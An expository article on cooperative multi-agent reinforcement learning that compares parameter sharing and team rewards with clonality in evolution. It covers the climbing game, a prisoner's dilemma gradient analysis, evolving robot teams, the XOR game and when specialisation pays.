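Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The puzzle is to decide whether a grid can be filled using a few types of square tile, given rules about which types may be neighbours. In the team task, the environment picks two squares of the grid at random and reveals one to each member, who then names a tile for it. The team loses a point only if both members saw the same square and named different tiles, if the squares are neighbours and the tiles break a rule, or if the corner square has the wrong tile. The two members can be certain of losing nothing only if they follow the same legal arrangement of the whole grid. With a grid of 1,024 squares on a side, the environment needs only 40 steps to reveal the positions bit by bit, but the members' policies have to cover more than a million squares.

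The two members have the same goal. If each saw both squares, they would only need to choose a legal pair of tiles for those squares and could ignore the rest of the grid. The task is hard because each must choose a tile that fits the other's without seeing the other's tile or square.

A single agent with a partial view can condense its history into a belief state, a probability for each possible state of the world. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the jump from PSPACE to NEXP occurs because team members have no common belief state, and a channel that made all observations public would turn the decentralised problem into a centralised one. But Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they considered. The two findings are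 compatible if communication is limited or reduces the payoff, since the members must then also work out what is worth sending.

NEXP-completeness concerns exact solutions in the worst case, so it does not imply that a particular trained team will do badly. Goldman and Zilberstein also gave polynomial-time algorithms for some useful classes of goal-oriented task. But the result still applies to centralised training, because the planner in the proof already knows the whole model and computes every member's policy together. The members act separately only afterwards.

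### The climbing game

Members can fail to coordinate even when there is nothing to observe. In the climbing game, which *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) credits to Claus and Boutilier (1998), two members each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the number in the table for their pair of actions.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C | Average against a random partner |
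|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **Play B** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **Play C** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither member randomises. If both play A, they get 11, and if both play B, they get 7. Either way, a member who switches alone lowers the payoff. When both play C, they get 5, and the row member can raise this to 6 by switching to B.

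When two members begin learning together, both act more or less at random. The row member finds that A and B are very bad on average and that C is mildly good, so it settles on C. The column member's averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so it also settles on C. The row member then discovers that B yields 6 against C and switches to B, after which the column member gains by switching to B as well. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how they stop at this point. If either member alone switched to A, the payoff would be −30.

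Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) defines it as learners preferring a worse equilibrium to a better one because each member's action in the worse one does better against partners who act arbitrarily. The payoffs in the climbing game are fixed, so this problem is different from learning from a noisy team reward. Even a member who knew the whole table would correctly choose C against a random partner. If the partner divides its other choices evenly between B and C, A becomes the row member's best action only when the partner plays A more than about 61 per cent of the time.

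The failure also affects the deep-learning methods used for larger tasks. Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found it both in methods that estimate the value of actions and in policy-gradient methods. They got round it by training the agents on versions of the task with altered rewards, then transferring what they had learned to the original task. In the climbing game, the baseline in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* settled in the local optimum, but an optimistic version, which gives less weight to disappointing outcomes, reached the global one. Optimism helps here because a bad result from A is caused by the partner's action and goes away once the partner also plays A. In a task where A sometimes gave bad results whatever the partner did, the same optimism could mislead the agents.

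### Teams that share one policy

Parameter sharing allows only joint policies in which all members use the same rule. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) studied such policies in games where interchangeable members share one payoff. They proved that if no small change to the shared policy raises the payoff, then no single member can raise it by changing its own policy, however large the change.

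The proof starts from the assumption that one member could gain by switching to some action. Every member then shifts a tiny probability δ to that action. With *n* members, the chance that exactly one switches is roughly proportional to *n*δ, while the chance that two or more do is of order δ², which is negligible for small δ. A switch by exactly one member raises the payoff by assumption, so a small enough shift improves the shared policy, which therefore was not a local optimum. Once training has reached a local optimum, retraining one member can't raise the payoff, and at least two must change.

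Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. If the taxis share a policy and nothing tells them apart, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, for an average of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because every choice averages 1.5 when the other taxi tosses a coin. Randomising helps only because the taxis share a policy. Yüksel and Saldi showed that when a team can give each member its own policy, private randomising does not improve the team's performance.

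The coin-tossing optimum is also fragile. If one taxi begins to lean towards home, the other does best by always going to work, and both drift away from the shared policy. Emmons and colleagues proved that, except in certain degenerate games, a local optimum among shared policies remains stable when members make small, differing changes together if and only if it involves no randomising. They then searched for the best shared policy in randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. Depending on the size of the game, that policy involved randomising, and so was unstable, in 36 to 60 per cent of cases. It never involved randomising in games that gave the highest payoffs when everyone chose the same action.

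Neither result guarantees that the shared optimum is good. The climbing game shows how poor it can be, after a small change. In the original game, B against C pays 6 or 0 depending on who plays which. Suppose instead that a coin toss assigns the members to rows and columns, and the shared policy does not know the result. A mismatch of B and C then pays 3 on average, and the other payoffs stay the same. A policy that starts out random moves towards C, as before, but now it stays there, because a member who switched to B would get 3 on average instead of 5. The theorem holds, but the team gets 5, compared with the 7 that two separate learners reached and the possible 11.

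A founder's mutation could switch a whole clonal group to A in one generation, but gradient training changes a shared policy gradually. As the policy moves from C towards A, the team's average falls below 5 and stays there until the policy plays A more than five-eighths of the time.

The theorem also requires that the policy can move an arbitrarily small probability to any single action, which a policy that draws continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution cannot do. Emmons and colleagues point out that in practice it may be impossible to verify how close a trained policy is to a local optimum. However, the policy is still an approximate equilibrium if it is only near a local optimum or if payoffs differ slightly between members.

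An identical payoff removes conflict of interest as long as members bear no private costs, but members can still have different information and may need to change their behavior together to improve the result. When a team with a common reward underperforms, its members may be stuck because none of them can improve the result by changing alone. Poor performance alone is therefore not evidence that any of them is working against the rest.

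## Does sharing parameters do the work that clonality does?

Clonality gives the cells of a body both shared instructions and a shared fate, but in a trained team, designers choose separately whether the agents share weights and whether they share rewards. This allows four combinations for the ten robots in the token arena.

| | Common team reward | Own rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared weights** | One network controls all ten robots, and the team's total points reinforce every robot's actions | One network controls all ten robots, and each robot's own points reinforce that robot's actions |
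| **Separate weights** | Ten networks, each trained on the team's total points | Ten networks, each trained on one robot's own points |

Training robots with shared weights but individual rewards tests whether parameter sharing can have the same effect as clonality. Selection favours help between clones even when parents are chosen for their individual success. If shared weights had the same effect, the robots would learn to help one another even when each was rewarded only for its own points.

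### Evolving robots under all four conditions

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested the evolutionary versions of the two choices in every combination. They simulated ten of the sugar-cube robots in an arena 50 centimetres square. A 256-bit genome set the 32 connection weights of each robot's neural network. A clonal team had ten copies of one genome, while a mixed team had ten different genomes from the whole population, so its members were on average no more alike than random members of the population.

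Under individual selection, a robot's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its own points, whatever team it came from. Under team selection, a team's chance was proportional to the total points of its ten members. To make each new robot for a mixed team, the program then took a random member from each of two parent teams and combined their genomes.

The three tasks used the same two kinds of token, a small one worth a point to the robot that pushed it and a large one worth a point to every member, but differed in how much cooperation they required:

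- Six small tokens. No cooperation was needed.
- Four large tokens. Robots had to cooperate, but helping cost nothing, because there was nothing else to earn.
- Six small and four large tokens. A robot that helped with a large token earned no more from it than its idle team-mates did, and it gave up time that it could have spent on small ones. Helping was therefore altruistic.

Each population had 100 teams, and each team had ten three-minute trials per generation. The experimenters did 20 evolutionary runs of 300 generations each for every combination of team, selection and task. They then tested the best team from each run another 1,000 times.

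| Task | Clones, team selection | Clones, individual selection | Mixed, individual selection | Mixed, team selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tokens only | Middle | Middle | Highest, near the maximum | Lowest |
| Large tokens only | High | High | Low | Low |
| Small and large tokens | High; favoured large tokens | High; favoured large tokens | Low; favoured small tokens | Low; favoured large tokens |

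Clonal teams did about equally well under both kinds of selection, with no significant difference in any of the three tasks (P = 0.34, 0.84 and 0.31). With only large tokens, the best clonal scores were up to 70 per cent higher than the mixed ones.

Mixed teams did better on small tokens because their populations tested more genomes. A mixed population tested 1,000 genomes per generation, while a clonal one tested only 100 but ran ten times as many trials of each. When Waibel and colleagues gave clonal teams one trial instead of ten and cut the mixed population to 100 robots, the mixed teams' advantage disappeared.

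The same correction did not remove the clones' lead on large tokens. The experimenters then also changed the points so that the two robots that moved a large token got five each and the others got none. With this change, mixed teams under individual selection beat mixed teams under team selection but still did worse than the clones. Waibel and colleagues suggest that a clone has to coordinate with only one kind of partner, while a robot in a mixed team has to coordinate with nine kinds, which change every generation.

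They used the same change in points to show how altruism breaks down. Mixed teams evolved under individual selection with small and large tokens. For the first 300 generations, only the two robots that moved a large token got points for it, and the teams collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. From generation 300 on, every member got one point for each large token. By generation 500, the teams collected a smaller share of the large tokens than of the small ones, and their total score had fallen. A robot that ignored large tokens still got its point from them, so it outscored the team-mates that pushed them. In clonal teams, whether helping put a robot at a disadvantage made no difference to which tokens the robots collected.

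An earlier version of the work, Waibel (2007), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Artificial Ants*, turned these results into guidelines.

| Situation | Clones, team selection | Clones, individual selection | Mixed, individual selection | Mixed, team selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation needed, contributions known | Some drawbacks | Some drawbacks | Suitable | Not recommended |
| Cooperation needed, contributions known | Suitable | Some drawbacks | Some drawbacks | Not recommended |
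| Contributions unknown, any task | Suitable | Some drawbacks | Not recommended | Not recommended |

The 2009 paper calls clonal teams a safe choice when it is hard to tell how much cooperation a task needs. It recommends using many teams, because a small number of them may settle too early on a poor solution. The advice excludes tasks that reward specialisation. The experiments did not test relatedness between 0 and 1.

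The same group found a similar pattern in two other tasks. In *Evolution of Altruistic Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues simulated 20 artificial ants. A small food item gave 1.0 point to the ant that carried it, and a large item gave 0.8 points to every ant. Altruists remained less than 10 per cent of mixed teams under individual selection but became common in the other three conditions.

In the other task, robots could emit light near food or poison. Signalling food put the signaller at a disadvantage because it drew competitors to a source where only eight of the ten robots could feed at once. The ability to signal raised performance by 7.1 to 16.7 per cent in the three conditions with clones, team selection or both, but lowered it by 4.7 per cent in mixed teams under individual selection.

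Mixed teams under team selection were altruistic in both tasks but performed no better than the selfish mixed teams. Floreano and colleagues think this is because the program broke up good teams in every generation and put their members' offspring into new ones.

Clonality did not solve every coordination problem either. In 12 of the 20 runs with clones and team selection, the robots learned to signal food. In the other eight they learned to signal poison, which was less efficient, and no team that did so ever switched. All ten robots in a team carried every mutation, but a change to the signal without a matching change to the response would have ruined the communication system.

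In *Methods for Artificial Evolution of Truly Cooperative Robots*, Floreano and Keller describe designers who wanted small aircraft to set up a radio link between rescuers on the ground. The designers measured success by how much data got through. They could not reward aircraft individually because this measure does not show what each one contributed, so they used clones and team selection.

### How selection on clones takes account of helping

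Individual selection among clones gives the same result as team selection because, in these experiments, a genome's chance of being passed on is proportional to the total points of all the robots that carry it. When two clones push in a large token, all ten copies of the genome get a point. If one of them pushes in a small token instead, only one copy does. A genome that leads its robots to help therefore gets ten points for each large token, even though robots are selected individually.

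This depends on a robot's chance of reproducing rising in strict proportion to its points. A rule that selected only the top scorers might favour a genome whose copies scored very unequally. Waibel and colleagues checked this by breeding from only the best 30 per cent, and still found no significant difference between the clonal conditions in any task.

Gradient training with shared weights and own rewards omits most of these points. Suppose two members share a policy with weights θ, and member 1 receives the payoff *G*₁. Its payoff depends on both members' actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and both depend on θ. The gradient of its expected payoff therefore has two parts:

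$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[G_1] = \mathbb{E}\big[G_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_1)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[G_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_2)\big].$$

The first part is the effect of member 1's own action on its payoff. The second, a cross term, is the effect of its partner's action on that payoff. With own rewards, training reinforces each member's actions by that member's payoff alone, so it computes the first part for each member but not the cross terms.

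### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

The omission can reverse the direction of learning. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When player 1 cooperates with probability *p*₁ and player 2 with probability *p*₂, player 1's expected payoff is

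*u*₁ = 1 − *p*₁ + 4*p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂.

Its rate of change with player 1's own probability is −1 − *p*₂, which is always negative. Its rate of change with player 2's probability is 4 − *p*₁, which is always positive. If both players run the same policy, then *p*₁ = *p*₂ = *p*, and a change in the weights moves both probabilities together. The true gradient of each player's payoff is the sum of the two effects:

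(−*p* − 1) + (4 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate with probability *p*. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Training on the sum of their rewards gives each player a gradient of 3 − 2*p*, which is at least 1 for every possible *p*, so it always favours more cooperation. Training each player on its own reward gives −*p* − 1, which always favours defection. If the players start at *p* = 0.5, each expects 2.25 points, but own-reward training moves both towards certain defection, where each gets 1. Both rewards fall because each player's training ignores how that player's choices affect the other's reward.

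Hamilton's rule describes the same difference. A small increase in cooperation costs a player *c* = 1 + *p* and gives its partner *b* = 4 − *p*, so selection favours it when *r*(4 − *p*) > 1 + *p*. Between clones, *r* is 1 and this condition always holds. Own-reward training behaves as if *r* were 0, even though the players' weights are identical. Starting from *p* = 0, selection favours some cooperation when *r* exceeds 1/4, but favours full cooperation (*p* = 1) only when *r* exceeds 2/3.

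A common team reward restores the missing terms. Let both players receive the total payoff, *u*₁ + *u*₂. The gradient for player 1's action now includes its effect on its own payoff, −1 − *p*, and its effect on its partner's, 4 − *p*, which again add up to 3 − 2*p*. The same is true for a team of any size, because

$$\sum_i G_i \sum_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_j) = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i G_i\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_j).$$

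Training on a common team reward reinforces each member's actions with everyone's total payoff. This gives the same sum, in a different order, as the full gradient with all the cross terms, in which each member's payoff reinforces everyone's actions.

Suppose a single weight sets *p* through the logistic function, and *p* is 0.5. Before scaling by the learning rate, REINFORCE then raises the weight by half the reward for each cooperative action and lowers it by half the reward for each defection. One round has the following effects.

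| Outcome | Chance | Payoffs | Push with own rewards | Push with the team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1/4 | 3 and 3 | +3 | +6 |
| One cooperates | 1/2 | 0 and 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1/4 | 1 and 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | | | −0.75 | +1 |

The difference in sign comes from the rounds in which only one player cooperates. With own rewards, the defector's 5 points reinforce defection and the cooperator's 0 points reinforce nothing. With the team total, 5 points reinforce both actions equally, so the effects cancel. In the Price equation, the own-reward push of −0.375 per player splits into +0.25 from differences between pairs and −0.625 from differences within them. The pair is therefore in the same position as the altruists in mixed groups, even though its two players are copies.

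In the token arena, a large token is worth ten points to the team. When each robot is trained on its own rewards, a robot that helps push a large token gets only one of those points as reinforcement. The other nine reinforce whatever its team-mates were doing. Pushing a small token also earns the robot one point, so training reinforces helping with a large token no more than collecting a small one. But in the arena with only small tokens, the robots barely affect each other's points, so the cross terms are close to zero on average and omitting them removes noise from training.

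The evolutionary results and the gradients agree in three of the four conditions.

| Members | What counts | Robots with small and large tokens | Gradient in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Team's success | Favoured large tokens | 3 − 2*p*, towards cooperation |
| Identical | Own success | Favoured large tokens | −*p* − 1, towards defection |
| Different | Team's success | Favoured large tokens | 3 − 2*p*, towards cooperation |
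| Different | Own success | Favoured small tokens | −*p* − 1, towards defection |

When the agents have separate weights, *p* is the partner's probability of cooperating. Among the evolving robots, either clonality or team selection was enough to produce altruism. In gradient training, the reward alone determines whether the members learn to cooperate in this game. The common team reward therefore plays the role in training that clonality plays in evolution, and parameter sharing cannot replace it.

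### Nine hundred agents with one network

The calculation covers a single round, in which a player's choice cannot affect what its partner does later. Agents that meet repeatedly may cooperate for selfish reasons if others cooperate in return. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) studies this repeated setting with agents that share weights but receive individual rewards.

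The experiment used 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid whose opposite edges were joined. In each round, every agent either cooperated or defected with all four of its neighbours, and its reward was its average payoff from the four games. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave 0. If only one defected, the defector got 1 + *D* and the cooperator got −*D*, where *D* measures how harsh the dilemma is. Each agent saw only its own last action and those of its neighbours.

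All 900 agents shared one deep Q-learning network with 96 hidden units, which estimated the long-run value of each action. The agents usually chose the action with the higher estimated value, but a temperature setting made them sometimes try the other. The temperature fell during 95,000 training rounds, and its average over the first half of those rounds, *B*, measured how much the agents explored. Weng and Lee then stopped the learning and measured how often the agents cooperated over 5,000 more rounds. They ran each setting with 30 random seeds.

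Cooperation was high when the agents explored little, and fell steadily as either *B* or *D* increased. The highest *D* at which more than 55 per cent of actions were cooperative also fell steadily as *B* rose. The same decline appeared with 1,600 and 2,500 agents and with different network sizes, memory sizes, discount rates, loss functions and optimisers.

At *D* = 0.25, the difference between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as *B* rose, but learning remained stable. Weng and Lee conclude that a single network cannot represent the conflicting experience of so many agents. Four cooperating neighbours may indicate stable cooperation early in training and may just be noise later, but the network receives the same input in both cases.

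The best evidence for this explanation is that cooperation no longer declined with exploration, and even rose slightly, when the network also received the current temperature and the progress of training. Adding the temperature alone raised cooperation a little at low exploration but lowered it at high exploration. The payoffs were the same throughout, so what the network observed affected cooperation.

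Another experiment is less convincing. Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. As exploration increased, the highest *D* the groups could reach before cooperation collapsed fell at first but then partly recovered, which they take as evidence that sharing one network across all agents causes the collapse. However, the grouped agents cooperated so much less to begin with that Weng and Lee had to define collapse as falling below 15 per cent cooperation instead of 55 per cent. Sharing one network among all 900 agents therefore gave more cooperation at low exploration, and splitting it mainly made the decline less steep.

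Cooperation declined almost identically on the grid, on a modular network and on a random network in which every agent had four neighbours. The small-world network, which has some long-range links, was the only exception, with low cooperation at every level of exploration. These results do not support the abstract's claim that random networks eliminate cooperation.

Weng and Lee also argue that incentives alone cannot explain the collapse, since it occurs at fixed payoffs. But every agent in every experiment trained on its own reward, which leaves out the effect of its actions on its neighbours. In their game, cooperating for one round lowers an agent's own reward by *D* and raises its neighbours' rewards by 1 + *D* in total. The combined effect is therefore +1, however harsh the dilemma is.

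Like the own-reward gradient, Q-learning omits the neighbours' gain, because it estimates only an action's value to the agent taking it. Cooperation can then benefit that agent only if it makes the neighbours more cooperative later, and exploration makes their responses less reliable. That would also explain why cooperation collapses as exploration rises, and fit the finding that harsher payoffs make the collapse worse. A run with a common team reward would help separate the two explanations. If cooperation still collapsed, the problem would lie in what the network can represent; otherwise, the omission of the neighbours' gain would be the more likely cause.

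### Pooled experience without competing lineages

Parameter sharing also lets agents learn from each other's experience, which clonality alone does not. Ten copies of a robot genome give a better estimate of how good that genome is, but nothing a robot encounters during a trial changes the genome. Evolution uses the robots' experience only through the points they earn. In Weng and Lee's study, 900 agents over 95,000 rounds produced about 85 million records of a situation, an action and its result. All of these went into a memory that one network learned from, so an agent could avoid a mistake that only another agent had made.

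This also softens the trade-off in the robot experiments, where clonal populations tested fewer genomes and mixed ones tested each genome less thoroughly. A trained policy usually chooses its actions partly at random, so ten members with the same weights can try ten different things in one attempt, and the shared network can learn from all ten.

A team with shared weights has no heritable variation among its members. The cells of a body mutate as they divide, and a mutant lineage that multiplies at the expense of other cells can become a cancer. Members that share weights all receive the same ones after each update, so none can keep a selfish variant or pass one on. Separate weights would make the members different but wouldn't produce competing lineages, because successful members do not multiply and replace the others.

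Selfish behaviour can still spread through a team that shares weights if each player is trained on its own reward. When one player defects and gets 5 points while its partner gets 0, training makes defection more likely in both. The defector gains no lasting advantage over its partner, since they have the same weights after the update. As training continues, both come to defect and get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

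A biologist might look for conflict in such a team by comparing the success of different variants within it, as one would with cheating cells. This comparison would show no difference because the team has only one variant, even though its members had learned to treat each other as strangers.

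## When do agents with the same weights specialise, and is it like germ and soma?

Agents on a team that share one set of weights can come to do different work, much as cells in a body carry the same genes and still become skin, nerve or gut. A network with fixed weights has the same action probabilities for the same input, so any difference in what the agents do has to come from their inputs or from chance.

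Inputs usually differ without anyone arranging it, as the sensor readings of the robots in the token arena do. Engineers can also add an input that differs on purpose, the simplest being a label, a number that identifies the member. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that one network can represent every member's best policy if each observation includes the label. No two members can then have the same observation, so the network can follow member 1's best policy on observations marked 1, member 2's on those marked 2, and so on. Training may still fail to find these policies. A description of a role works in the same way as a label, as when engineers tell one copy of a language model to plan and another to check.

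### Two members that must differ

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) analyses the XOR game, in which a team that shares weights cannot reach the best average score. Two members each choose one of two actions at the same time, with nothing to observe. The team scores 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. As with the two taxis, the best shared policy is a fair coin toss. A policy that picks the first action with probability *α* scores 2*α*(1 − *α*) on average, which is never more than 0.5. Two members with separate weights can score 1 every time, because one can always take the first action and the other the second.

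The reward lost by sharing a policy can grow quickly with team size. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a team of *n* members, where *n* is even, who each choose 0 or 1. The team scores 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. Separate policies can always score 1. Under the best shared policy, each member tosses a fair coin, so each combination has probability 1/2ⁿ. Two combinations win, so the shared policy earns 2/2ⁿ of the optimum. This is 1/2 for two members, 1/8 for four and 1/512 for ten.

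The decline is this steep because the reward requires particular members to choose particular actions. If the team were rewarded for any even split, ten members tossing coins would succeed about 25 per cent of the time, and a hundred would still succeed about 8 per cent of the time. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) extends the XOR game to *n* members and *n* actions, with a reward only if all the actions differ. The decline is steep again in this game, where ten members choosing at random would succeed about four times in 10,000 attempts.

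### Breaking the tie

Labels solve the XOR game because the shared policy can be "left if 1, right if 2". Members without labels can use private randomness if they can communicate. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* shows that when each member draws random bits and shares them, the chance of solving the game equals the chance that the bits give the members an order they agree on. Two members fail only if they draw the same bits, which happens half the time with one bit each and once in 1,024 attempts on average with ten.

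Memory can turn a chance difference between members into lasting roles. Suppose two members play the XOR game many times, learn after each round whether they scored, and remember their own last action. Both can then follow the same rule of repeating the last action after a success and tossing a coin after a failure. On average they fail once before their first success, and never after it. Over 100 rounds they score about 99, compared with about 50 for members without memory. One member ends up always going left and the other always going right, although they run the same weights and began in the same state.

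A random signal that everyone can see doesn't have this effect, because identical members would all respond to it identically. It helps only members that already follow different rules. In *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026), each agent has its own map from the shared signal to an action. If the signal is a coin flip, agent 1 could go left and agent 2 right on heads, and the reverse on tails. The team then uses both solutions equally often and never fails, without sending messages. Agents that randomise independently can't do this, even with different weights.

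Another remedy is to let the members act in order, with each one seeing the actions of those before it. Fu and colleagues show that such a policy can learn all the solutions of the XOR game, even in versions with more players, which have many solutions. But the members must broadcast their actions, so they no longer act on their own observations alone. They also need to know who goes first, which amounts to giving each one a label.

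Giving each member its own weights also works. Fu and colleagues prove that gradient training with separate policies can reach an optimal solution of the XOR game, and note that the starting weights can determine which one. Separate or label-dependent policies outperformed a leading weight-sharing method in many scenarios in the video game StarCraft II and a football simulator.

Separate weights have a drawback too, because updates that would each raise the team's reward alone can lower it when made together. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, two members each draw a number, and the team's reward is the product of the two. The numbers initially average −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06. The first member gains by raising its average because its partner's is positive, and the second gains by lowering its average because its partner's is negative. If both move by one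 unit at once, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to about −0.56. If the first member moves before the second decides, the second's best move is to raise its average too, and the expected reward rises to about 0.94. Kuba and colleagues therefore designed training methods in which the members update in turn.

Many methods fall between full sharing and full separation. Some share only certain layers of the network, and others switch off different weights for different members. HetDPS, the method in Hu, Pu and colleagues' *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), puts members into groups and gives each group a network. It records what the members do during training and fits a model that uses a member's identity and situation to predict what will happen to it. It measures how much the model's internal descriptions of any two members differ. At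 regular intervals, it clusters the members by this difference and matches the new clusters to the old ones to decide which network each group inherits.

In a task where 15 or 30 agents had to move to landmarks of their own colour, the measured distances closely matched the colours. In StarCraft, the distances often did not follow unit types in easier battles, but they did in harder ones. Differences also appeared in teams of one unit type, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a division of roles that arose from the members' interactions with their surroundings. HetDPS scored as well as or better than the alternatives in all the tasks.

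In Hu and colleagues' figures, training with HetDPS ran at 71 per cent of the speed of full sharing, compared with 95 per cent for fully separate networks, although they say that measuring the differences does not slow training much. HetDPS responds to differences that already exist. In a single round of the XOR game, nothing that happens to one member distinguishes it from the other, so the method would have no basis for separating them.

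### Hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2019 is a well-known early case of division of labour under shared weights. They put small teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Each hider received +1 when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. At the start of each game, the seekers had to wait while the hiders prepared.

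The hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place. To finish in time they had to divide the work, and different hiders brought different boxes. They did this even though all the agents ran the same weights, with each agent observing and acting separately. Agents with separate weights went through the same stages of strategy and counter-strategy but needed more experience to do so.

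The experiment did not assign jobs to the hiders. They stood in different places and could see one another and the boxes, which gave the network enough information to send them to different boxes. A hider that fetched one box could do something else in the next game, so the hiders did not specialise in the sense of taking on lasting roles.

### When it pays to be different

Being able to specialise is only useful if the reward favours it. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out which rewards favour specialisation. In their model, *N* members each divide one unit of effort among *M* tasks. An inner aggregator turns the members' efforts on each task into a score for that task, and an outer aggregator turns the task scores into the team's reward. If the tasks were rooms to search, a room's score might be the most effort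 any one member spent on it, and the team's reward might be the average of the rooms' scores.

The answer depends on how the aggregators respond to inequality. A function is Schur-convex if it never falls when the same total is divided more unequally, and Schur-concave if it never rises. Suppose two members put a total effort of 1 into a task. Their efforts are 1 and 0 if one member does everything, and 0.5 and 0.5 if they share equally. The maximum is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it is Schur-convex. The minimum is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so it is Schur-concave. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so it is both Schur-convex and Schur-concave.

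Amir and colleagues define the heterogeneity gain as the reward of the best team whose members are free to differ, minus the reward of the best team whose members all divide their effort identically. They prove that the gain is positive if the inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex and the reward rises with every task score, except when the best identical team puts all its effort into one task. The proof starts from the best identical team and concentrates effort in fewer members while keeping each task's total effort the same, so any task score that changes must rise. If the inner aggregator is Schur-concave, the reverse rearrangement, which spreads each task's effort evenly, shows that the gain is zero.

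In a simple example, two members each divide one unit of effort between two tasks. A task's score is the larger of the two efforts put into it, and the reward is the average of the task scores. If both members put *c* into the first task and 1 − *c* into the second, the scores are *c* and 1 − *c*, so the reward is 0.5 whatever *c* is. If each member puts all its effort into a different task, both scores are 1 and the reward is 1, a gain of 0.5. With *M* tasks and at least as many members, a team of identical members gets 1/*M* and a team of specialists gets 1, so the gain is (*M* − 1)/*M*.

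Amir and colleagues then trained two-agent teams on two tasks, using either one shared network or a separate network for each agent, and measured the gain.

| Task score | Team reward | Best identical pair | Best pair free to differ | Predicted gain | Learned gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger effort | Average task score | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.496 |
| Larger effort | Lower task score | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.504 |
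| Larger effort | Higher task score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Average effort | Lower task score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Smaller effort | Average task score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.002 |

The third row shows why the outer aggregator matters. If only the best task counts, the team gains nothing by dividing up the tasks. With four members and four tasks, the learned gains for the first two kinds of reward were 0.722 and 0.690, a little below the predicted 0.75.

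In this theory, members of an identical team must act alike, but agents that share weights can act differently if their policy is random. If each member must put all its effort into one task and the reward is the lower task score, the game becomes the XOR game. An identical team scores 0 because both members must choose the same task, and the predicted gain is 1. But Fu and colleagues showed that a shared policy that tosses a coin would average 0.5. The measured gain was 1, as predicted, so the shared network must have scored 0, which would happen if both members always took its most probable action. The theory therefore gives an upper limit on the reward lost by sharing weights in such a game, and members that can randomise may lose less.

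The predictions held up fairly well in tasks with movement. In one, members had to approach goals in a plane, and their efforts depended on how close they were to each goal. When the reward was the lower of the two task scores and each score came from the closer member, the shared network sent both members to the midpoint between the goals. Separate networks sent them to different goals, for a gain of 0.21. In a football drill where the team had to attend to both the ball and an opponent, the two rewards that the theory favoured gave gains of 1.76 and 1.18, and two others gave gains close to zero. The evidence was weaker in a game of tag with two chasers, where one reward that should have favoured specialists gave a gain of 0.36, with a standard deviation of 1.44 across training runs.

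Amir and colleagues also used an algorithm to search for reward functions that maximise the gain. It arrived at convex inner aggregators and concave outer ones, even when it started from the opposite combination. They leave open how a task's physical rules, rather than its reward, might make specialists useful.

Their most important result for shared weights came when they repeated the task with two goals but gave the members a sensor that detected other members nearby. As they increased the sensor's range from 0 to 0.35, the advantage of separate networks shrank until it disappeared. The reward still favoured members that behaved differently, but members with the same weights could now detect each other and go to different goals. The experiment used only four training runs, though earlier research had found the same effect.

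### Cells that swim and cells that divide

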